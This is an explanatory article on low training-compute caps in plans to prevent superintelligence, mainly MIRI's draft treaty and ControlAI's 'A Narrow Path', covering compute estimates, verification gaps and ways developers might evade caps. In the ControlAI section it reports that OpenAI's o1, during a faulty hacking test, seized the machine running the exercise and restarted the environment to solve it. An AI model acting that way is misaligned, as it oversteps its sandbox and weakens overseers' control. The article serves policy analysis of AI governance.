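# Low training-compute caps in plans that aim only to prevent superintelligence

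## What is a training-compute cap, and where is the frontier now?

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to produce an AI model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer may not start a 10^25 FLOP training run, regardless of what the model is for or how harmless it might turn out to be.

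Several plans to prevent superintelligence contain such a cap. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that performs at about human level across those tasks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have drafted an international agreement that includes a cap. "A Narrow Path", a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, and "Keep the Future Human", an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also propose caps. Superintelligence does not exist yet, but these caps would limit general AI near or below the scale of today's strongest models. This raises the question of why plans that aim only to prevent superintelligence would restrict AI so broadly.

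A plan of this kind has an aim (the outcome it must prevent), an instrument (the quantity the law limits) and a level (the number at which the limit is set). Arguments about caps often conflate the three. Someone can share MIRI's aim entirely and still think that compute is the wrong quantity to limit, or accept a limit on compute and think 10^24 is absurdly low.

A proposal can also state an aim without setting a cap. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning. The statement gives no compute level or other measurable limit, so we can't infer from a signature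 whether the signer would accept a cap.

### How training uses compute

A language model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the text better. The remaining prediction error is called the pre-training loss. Next comes post-training, which today is largely reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants at this stage. Inference is the use of the finished model to get answers or actions from it. One answer takes very little compute, but for a popular system the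 total across all users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A cap on training compute does not limit inference.

Two simple calculations can each estimate the training compute of a run. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of training text, because pre-training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

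The other sum begins with the chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* there is leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, so at full speed those chips would have got through some 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Real runs manage perhaps a third of full speed, which leaves roughly 2 × 10^25. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps the most widely used public database of such figures, gives the same number in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. (This is probably not independent confirmation, since outsiders have had little besides the leak to go on.)

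Estimates and rules differ on what counts as training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, whereas the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The definition can change which of two models ranks higher. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 on the final run alone, but probably more once the experiments leading up to that run are counted. FLOP counts also ignore numerical precision. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as one FLOP, the same as an operation on 16-bit numbers, even though chips perform it faster. The text of a cap has to specify what is counted and how, because developers will otherwise choose the definitions that favour them.

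### Why the plans limit compute and not capability

MIRI's researchers say they would ideally forbid dangerous capabilities directly. But nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and if it is dangerous enough, containing it may then be impossible. A developer has to settle the model's size, the amount of data and the number of chips before training begins, so a regulator can calculate the training compute in advance and refuse permission before the model exists.

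*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists other advantages of regulating compute: nobody can train a model without it, it is objective and quantifiable, and an inspector can verify it after the run. Compute is also expensive, so a limit can leave universities, small companies and individual researchers unaffected. This is true only of high limits, though. MIRI's researchers estimate that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, which many organisations other than the AI giants could afford.

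Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks data centres with satellite images and building permits. The largest one it knows of, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. But a cap applies to training runs, which satellite images don't show. If the chips work at 40 percent of full speed, a site of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about four days and 10^24 in about an hour. Inspectors can use outside evidence to identify who could break a cap, but to establish that nobody has, they need access to the operator's records or to monitoring on the site. The lower the cap, the more they depend on that access.

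### How loosely compute tracks capability

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The relation between compute and loss is smooth and well measured, and developers use formulas called scaling laws to forecast large runs from small ones. The relation between loss and capabilities is less regular. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers regard jumps like this as an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that all-or-nothing is often the score that matters, because a sum is either right or wrong. MIRI's researchers raise the more basic difficulty that scaling laws hold for fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and both are improving fast.

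Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. In December 2026 Kaplan compared the pre-training losses of various models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capability across many benchmarks. The fullest account of the numbers is in Chinese, by 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have practically the same loss, and the later o3 has a slightly lower one, yet the three score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them and scores 137. Reinforcement learning explains most of this, and at first it took little compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training. Adding the two kinds of training into a single total therefore hides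 how much more the second kind improved capability per operation.

These comparisons are imperfect. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the companies measure loss on different datasets and that the capability scores come from different test configurations. These problems are less likely to explain differences between models from the same company. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

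Training compute is most useful as a proxy for capability when comparing models from the same period that use the same general method, because more compute tends to produce more capability among such models. It is much less informative across years and methods. Algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for any given capability, so a fixed cap in a treaty would allow more capable models over time.

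### The frontier in December 2026

"The frontier" can mean the most capable models or the most compute anyone has used to train one. In 2026, the most capable models are no longer the ones trained with the most compute.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The first model it puts above 10^26 FLOP is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026.

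Other models are the most capable. On the AECI scale, 机器之心 reports 179.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An Anthropic model available only internally scores 186.3. On December 4, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases considerably less.

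The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training, based on a clarification from Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, stressed the word "most". The disclosure is compatible with the very largest Claude models lying above the line, and Nesov uses an estimate of 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5. That is an outsider's guess, and in the same comment Nesov cut an earlier estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models to well under half its previous value. Every figure in the table is an estimate, except for the upper bound that Anthropic has stated.

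| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | estimate, Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | about 3.3 × 10^24 | calculated from DeepSeek's published figures; pre-training only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 4 × 10^24 | estimate, MIRI |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | above 10^26 | estimate, Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | estimate, Epoch AI |
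| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 5 × 10^24 | estimate, MIRI |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | below 10^26 | developer's statement |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | perhaps 3 × 10^26 | guess by Nesov, in the thread by backslashN |
| Anthropic's next large model | pre-training due January 2027 | perhaps 1.5 × 10^27 | guess by Nesov, in the thread by backslashN |

The table has no row for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model from mid-2025 still heads the list of known runs, which may reflect secrecy as much as restraint. Developers often publish too little for a direct calculation of compute. When Epoch AI set out to find every model above 10^25 FLOP, it searched benchmark tables for scores as good as those of models known to be that large, and only then tried to estimate the compute. That method is sensible for building a database, but an inspector enforcing a cap would need the developer's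 own records, because the method infers compute from capabilities that already exist.

Another reason the largest training runs have not kept growing at the old pace is that the chips have other uses, which companies seem to find more valuable than one enormous run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 and needed a large share of them to serve its users and run experiments.

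According to 机器之心, Kaplan concludes from Anthropic's numbers that a developer might stay at the frontier of capability without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, a cap at 10^26 would look like a freeze at roughly today's level but would hardly slow the leading developers. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which nobody knows. The disclosure is a reason to set caps lower, and also a reason to trust caps less.

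### Thresholds that trigger duties

Governments already write compute thresholds into law, though not to cap training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider then has extra obligations, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 FLOP, a figure New York's RAISE Act also uses. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and empowers government bodies to check their claims.

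None of these laws forbids a training run. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on additional duties but can continue, so setting the threshold slightly wrong does only modest harm. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold this way, as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it. Under a cap, the same crude number makes the final decision on whether a run is allowed.

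The difference between a threshold that triggers duties and a cap grows with the number of models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, extrapolating from its own database, expected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. A threshold for duties at 10^26 would require safety documents for each of those 30 models, while a cap there would prohibit all of them, even though most might have done no harm.

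A compute threshold can also be too high. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25. The request looks less surprising now that so many of Anthropic's own models turn out to fall under 10^26. If a reporting threshold misses a model, legislators can lower it the following year. Those proposing the caps set them lower mainly because they do not think they would get a second chance if a cap were too high.

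MIRI's researchers proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. It would have made training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B illegal, though neither was ever the largest model of its day. A reader of MIRI's post noted the gap and suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility, not on any analysis of safety. MIRI replied that the post was largely an attempt to supply that analysis.

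## How did MIRI's researchers arrive at a cap of 10^24 FLOP?

The 10^24 FLOP cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that four MIRI researchers published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles and a commentary that explains the researchers' choices. They don't expect governments to adopt the treaty any time soon, but offer it as a goal to work towards. They ask readers to treat its numbers as guesses, which they explain in a companion post, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

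MIRI's researchers chose the cap of 10^24 FLOP by judgment, not from a formula. They looked at models that existed in 2025 and that they thought harmless, then set the cap low enough to allow for better algorithms and for what they didn't know. Their argument for the cap relies mostly on how much they didn't know.

### What the draft would forbid

Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other states can join. The two countries form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body runs the agreement day to day, and either country can veto its actions. Each member state enforces the bans on its own territory, and members normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the coalition.

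| Limit | What applies above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report a training run in advance and get it approved; the technical body may monitor and pause it |
| 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may post-train a model that existed before the agreement |
| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out a training run |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

The draft also tightly controls training below the cap. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. A university lab that wanted to try a new architecture at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the cap, couldn't start until the technical body had added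 the architecture to the list.

The draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a developer can't fit more operations under the cap by switching to lower precision. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as training because they change a model's parameters. Producing synthetic training data doesn't change parameters, so on a plain reading it falls outside the total, although the approved list covers methods of generating data.

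The separate limit on post-training exists because Scher and colleagues could not see how to recall models that were already in circulation. They put the number trained with more than 10^24 FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025, and the weights (the parameters) of many such models are public. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they might stop anyone from improving them much. By rough estimates, DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and R1, which DeepSeek made by post-training V3, took 4 × 10^24 in total. That post-training therefore used several times 10^23 FLOP and would have been illegal. The limit applies to a run, and the draft's definitions don't settle whether successive runs add up, so it is unclear whether a developer could post-train the same old model ten times using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Inspectors would at least see those runs, since each is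 above 10^22 FLOP.

### How the text gets from superintelligence to ordinary training runs

In Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence. Because it is uncertain when further progress would produce superintelligence, parties must also not engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". Without this second prohibition, the treaty would be narrow and close to unenforceable, because nobody could tell whether a training run broke the promise until it was over. MIRI's researchers comment that they don't know where the point of no return lies, and that the agreement has to prevent people from building superintelligence by accident, which a ban that depended on the developer's intentions would not do.

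"Materially advance" is vague, but the later articles make it specific. They forbid a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP because it exceeds the limit, regardless of what the resulting model can do.

Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond humans in cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The paper's introduction uses the more usual definition, which compares AI with human abilities, so a system might meet one definition and not the other. An inspector can't apply either definition to a model that doesn't exist yet. The draft therefore requires the parties to assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits aimed to create superintelligence.

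That presumption matters most when the parties decide what to do about a violation. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, Article XII lets members act against a state or other actor on credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence. They would begin with measures such as sanctions and could, in the extreme case, turn to targeted cyber or military operations. Because of the presumption, they need to show only how much compute the developers used and that the developers had no permission, not what they were trying to build. This makes the agreement much easier to enforce. It also means that a company which secretly trained a large translation model would wrongly count in law as an attempted builder of superintelligence, though it would have some protection because any forceful response must be necessary and proportionate.

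Scher and colleagues also want to halt progress well short of superintelligence, before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research. This is partly because such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. It is also because a cap on training works only while existing models are safe to run. Once a model can do dangerous things at inference, or can find algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips, inspectors have to monitor what every copy of it is doing. The researchers think this is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model, and might be impossible.

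This argument for a low cap assumes that existing models are fairly harmless when people run them, but it doesn't require a guess about where superintelligence begins. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought the models that existed then did not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since. If models already in use can do much of the work of AI research, then by the researchers' reasoning a cap on training is no longer enough.

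### Why 10^24 and not some other number

The researchers say they want the world to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. They accept that too low a cap would waste a great deal of value, but one set too high would be very dangerous, and they say nobody knows how high is too high.

Scaling laws can't settle the question because they predict only loss, and only for fixed algorithms and data. Benchmarks could connect loss to real abilities, but they are often a poor guide to real work. MIRI adds that a halt might make solid predictions possible if it stopped progress on algorithms and data.

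MIRI's researchers describe their thresholds as bets. They are betting that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement takes effect. Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody checks what methods a developer uses, so the researchers assume that some people will go on improving algorithms illegally. They are betting that even the improved algorithms won't produce superintelligence with so little compute. The draft agreement has a monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP so that inspectors can keep out new methods there, and the bet on 10^24 only has to cover existing algorithms and data.

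The post gives some reasons to think the danger might be close. By late 2025, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help in developing biological or chemical weapons. There was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up work inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced plans for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. None of this shows that a 10^25 FLOP model would be dangerous. The researchers believed that the frontier models of the time, some trained with well over 10^26 FLOP, were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. They worried that nobody could measure well how close the danger was, because evaluations may not bring out everything a model can do.

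They then argue for caution by analogy with a driver in fog, who should brake hard if he knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is. Scher had used the same analogy in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*. It illustrates well why ignorance is no reason to carry on, but it doesn't show where to stop. A driver also gives up very little by braking, whereas the researchers admit that a low cap could give up a lot.

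The expected delay before the agreement takes effect lowers the cap further. The researchers imagine it taking effect one to two years after they wrote. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and add that more recent data suggest a much faster fall. At threefold a year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP after two years would be as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing.

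How much of the cap's lowness algorithmic progress explains depends on which models the cap is compared with. In the commentary on the draft, Scher and colleagues describe 10^24 FLOP as slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art, such as DeepSeek-V3. In the post, MIRI calls the thresholds far lower than today's frontier models. Both descriptions are fair, because V3 was close to the frontier in capability but far below it in compute. The cap is about three times lower than V3's training compute, and one year of algorithmic progress accounts for that whole gap. It is 500 times lower than Grok 4's, which is estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Two years of progress at threefold a year account for a factor of nine, and caution accounts for the rest.

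These reasons support a cap well below the frontier, but they would support 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 FLOP about as well as 10^24. The researchers say that they are not tied to the exact figures, and 10^24 is a sensible round number from which to start negotiations.

### The sixteen-chip limit

The lower limits depended more on practical considerations. The researchers set the threshold for monitoring at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users wouldn't cross it by mistake, and they chose the limit on unmonitored chips to match.

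One H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly twice as many 8-bit ones. Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit precision could in theory perform 3.2 × 10^16 operations a second. Real training runs use only part of that capacity. At 50 percent utilisation, which MIRI's researchers call realistic but optimistic, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that speed, someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could use up the unrestricted allowance of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would have to run them continuously for 730 days to reach the cap of 10^24.

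Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals but many institutions. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university lab. The draft tries to stop owners from avoiding the rule by splitting a cluster on paper. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same job, so three eight-chip servers in one building are over the limit. States would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

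MIRI's researchers admit that finding the chips would be hard. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. At the same utilisation as before, a developer would need about 390 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month and 39,000 to reach 10^26. A high cap would therefore be much easier to police. MIRI acknowledges this but says it chose not to give the point much weight.

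That choice is easier to defend than it looks. Lowering the cap adds a class of smaller violations that inspectors may well miss, without making a secret run of 10^26 FLOP any harder to find. If the danger begins far above 10^24, most of those smaller violations will be harmless, but they would still damage trust. American officials who suspect that China has a few hundred hidden chips, and who know that nobody could detect them, have a reason to doubt the whole arrangement, as do Chinese officials with the same suspicion about the United States.

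### The limits on research

A fixed cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues note that with algorithms improving threefold a year, the smallest cluster inspectors must watch shrinks by two-thirds each year, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A jump like that might come with little warning, and an approach to AI outside deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

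Article VIII therefore restricts research into training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly advance capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute required. It also restricts research into training across scattered chips outside monitored sites, and into better AI chips and ways to make them. The technical body classifies this research as either controlled, which states must monitor, or banned, in which case funding, teaching and publishing it are also prohibited. To check compliance, the two leading powers could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total.

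MIRI's researchers call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but their cap of 10^24 FLOP depends on it. Without limits on research, the cap would probably have to be lowered every year, or it would permit steadily stronger models.

### Stopping superintelligence or freezing the frontier

MIRI's researchers want to make sure that nobody ever trains a superintelligence or some other unacceptably dangerous AI. They hope that the unacceptable level of capability lies above the best existing models, but they don't know how far above, so they recommend a cap below the frontier as a precaution. Someone who worries about job losses might also want such a cap, to prevent any model better than the existing ones, because even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI's researchers discuss this aim but set it aside.

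For now, someone who wants to stop only superintelligence and someone who wants a freeze would set much the same cap. But if good tests showed that models trained with 10^25 FLOP were safe, only the first should want to raise it. A plan therefore really has the narrower aim only if its cap would change in response to such evidence. The draft does allow the technical body to test models and revise the thresholds.

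But its wording is sometimes broader than the post's. The preamble endorses measures to prevent the advancement of AI capabilities, without qualification. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also help with mass unemployment and the misuse of AI, so people may support it even if they don't fear misalignment (AI pursuing goals that its makers did not intend). They also suggest that world leaders might want to deal with problems such as unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the restrictions. Welcoming their support makes political sense, but if governments adopted such conditions, the cap could stay in place long after anyone had resolved the uncertainty that justifies it.

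### Exemptions

The training limits apply to all AI. The authors concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and say it should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers and image recognition. Other specialised systems would depend on exemptions, which the technical body may grant for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. With an exemption, a developer could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or have a run in the monitored band approved by default.

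No developer has a right to an exemption. One would be easy to write for a model that only reads X-rays, but much harder for a medical assistant built on a general language model, because the part of its training that uses the most compute is the general part, which the draft aims to restrict. The draft is more permissive about research. Work on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities, and the text says that the parties encourage it.

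The largest concession is that people may keep using existing models. They could run GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1 indefinitely and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP, although nobody could legally train either model from scratch again. MIRI's researchers think this preserves most of what is useful in present AI. The public would mainly lose future improvements.

### Earlier and later versions

The three FLOP limits and the sixteen-chip limit are older than the November draft. The same limits appear in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book mentions eight chips as a clearly safe limit.

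The earlier draft would have set up an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on existing UN bodies, with a conference in which every state had one vote and a 15-member council that decided most things by majority. The November draft gives decision-making power to the United States and China instead. Under the earlier draft, a developer who reported a run in the monitored band and heard nothing for 30 days could go ahead, whereas the November draft requires both powers to approve the run. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, needed a majority of the council in the earlier draft. They need consensus in the November draft, which allows either power to block an inspection of its own facilities. Each power would also run its own verification effort, drawing on its intelligence services.

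The research limits became narrower. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft restricted any improvement to frontier methods that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, along with all research into AI paradigms other than machine learning. The November text allows a good deal more, because it explicitly permits applied research and qualifies its limits with the words "significantly" and "dramatically". Those words also make disputes more likely, since someone has to judge in advance whether an idea will make a dramatic difference.

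The 2026 versions keep the same thresholds. MIRI repeated all of them in its May summary, and in July Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI, again with a ban above 10^24 FLOP. The new introduction cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and presents the agreement as an example of what that prohibition could look like in practice. The researchers had chosen 10^24 for an agreement that would take effect within one to two years. More than a year has passed without one, and algorithmic progress has already used up part of the margin they left for it.

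## What does ControlAI's plan forbid, and at what level of compute?

MIRI's draft relies mainly on compute limits, and restricts research to stop better algorithms from undermining them. ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, also limits compute, but it bans some kinds of AI regardless of how much compute went into them. Several of those bans would affect systems far weaker than a superintelligence, including some already on sale in 2024. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, published the plan in October of that year with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. They assume that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask how to ensure that nobody builds one for at least 20 years.

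The plan has three phases. In Phase 0 (Safety), individual countries pass laws and set up regulators straight away. Phase 1 (Stability) adds international institutions strong enough to withstand rogue developers and rivalry between states. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, and engineers use that knowledge to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

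Miotti explained the choice of 20 years on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in the episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He expects superintelligence within three to 15 years if nobody intervenes, and thinks governments need a long time to build institutions. The number also lets the authors check whether the measures together would hold for 20 years, much as one checks a proof, instead of asking vaguely whether each measure would help.

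He agreed with the host that ControlAI opposes only superintelligence, and said that at current rates AI would automate the vast majority of labour even without it. Parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with what he said.

### The four safety conditions

Phase 0 has to meet four conditions. An AI may not improve other AIs, be able to break out of its environment, or be "unbounded", meaning that its developer can't say in advance what it will be able to do. The fourth condition limits the general intelligence of AI systems to keep them below a superhuman level.

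Only the fourth condition directly concerns how capable an AI is overall. The first two exist to protect the others. Miotti argues that an AI that can improve itself, or get out of the system its developers confined it to, can get past any other limit the law sets. MIRI's researchers, who also aim only to prevent superintelligence, set a low limit because they didn't know where the danger begins. ControlAI shares that uncertainty, but it also restricts weaker systems that could help someone get around the limit.

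ControlAI's plan introduces the term "found systems" so that its ban on AIs improving AIs doesn't cover all software. A found system is one that a training process finds by mathematical optimisation, like the model behind ChatGPT, whereas people write ordinary programs line by line. Under the plan, no found system may improve another found system. Humans may still improve AI, and handwritten code may still optimise other handwritten code.

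Miotti's clear example of what he wants to prevent is using GPT-4 to help considerably in developing GPT-5. AI developers could still use AI to transcribe their meetings, and chip companies could use it to design chips. The podcast's host asked about an OpenAI researcher who gets a language model to write code and then uses the code to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti replied that such cases lie on a spectrum, that delegating more to the machine is more dangerous, and that courts would settle the details.

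Critics have objected to the ban on AIs improving AIs more than to the plan's other conditions. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) argues that the safety conditions are burdensome and that the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular. In the LessWrong discussion of *A Narrow Path*, a critic said the ban deals with few dangers that the other three conditions don't already cover, and would have dropped it and relied more on policies that respond to dangers as they appear. A defender of the plan answered that the definition of found systems makes the ban much less burdensome because it leaves most innocuous software alone. Another reader then asked whether the definition didn't cover nearly every useful AI system of the day, including ChatGPT.

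It does, since Miotti gives ChatGPT as an example of a found system. The exemption protects most software but very little of what people now call AI. By 2024, Miotti had already pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI said their own models sped up their engineers. AI companies rely on that kind of help much more now, so a ban on "considerable" help would disrupt everyday work at every leading developer. The critic's other point, that the ban adds little protection, is less convincing. If AIs are allowed to improve AIs freely, the compute needed for a given capability will probably fall faster, and any compute limit will become ineffective sooner.

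The ban on AIs that can break out would also have affected OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. Miotti cites OpenAI's report on a test in which o1 was given a faulty hacking exercise that couldn't be solved as set. By his account, the model got control of the machine running the exercise, started a new copy of the environment and solved the exercise there. It never left the server, and he acknowledges that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out, so he wants outside inspectors to decide such cases. A developer who found this ability in a model would have to remove or contain it, or give up the model.

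The condition on unbounded AIs is modelled on engineering, where a bridge's builder must calculate how much traffic it can carry before anyone drives over it. Miotti thinks narrow systems can meet such a standard fairly easily. A network that reads cancer scans can't hack a computer, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, produces only protein structures. He believes developers could bound general systems too, but says nobody has done it yet. They would have to show that the model lacks particular dangerous or illegal capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but wouldn't have to predict everything. One way might be to train it on no chemistry.

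This may be the strictest part of the plan in practice, because the developer has the burden of proof and there are almost no accepted methods of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. In 2025, AI companies released some models without being able to rule out that they could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This condition would have prohibited those releases, even if the training runs had been well within every compute limit.

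### How the plan uses compute

Compute limits serve the fourth condition. Miotti says that the simple solution would be to find the level of intelligence at which superintelligence begins, subtract a safety factor and stop there. Nobody can draw that line yet, because there is no established way to measure intelligence, so the plan uses compute as a stand-in. Developers need a licence to train models above a certain size. Cloud providers must know who their customers are and be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. (A reader on LessWrong worried that companies would hesitate to use a switch that costs them money, and suggested giving it to the regulator.)

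The plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre, at a level Miotti calls "pretty high". The limit is meant to create a breakout time, the arms-control term for the time between deciding to break the rules and succeeding. Suppose, for illustration, that the law allowed 10,000 H100 chips per site. At 40 percent of full speed, a secret run of 10^27 FLOP would take about eight years, which should give inspectors plenty of time to notice.

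Better algorithms would shorten that time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, after two years the same site could train an equally capable model in about eleven months. Another reader on LessWrong called this the plan's main weakness, because monitoring large data centres does little to stop people finding better algorithms. Developers could also split a run across many sites. Miotti replies that slow connections between sites make this inefficient, and that states would monitor and punish it.

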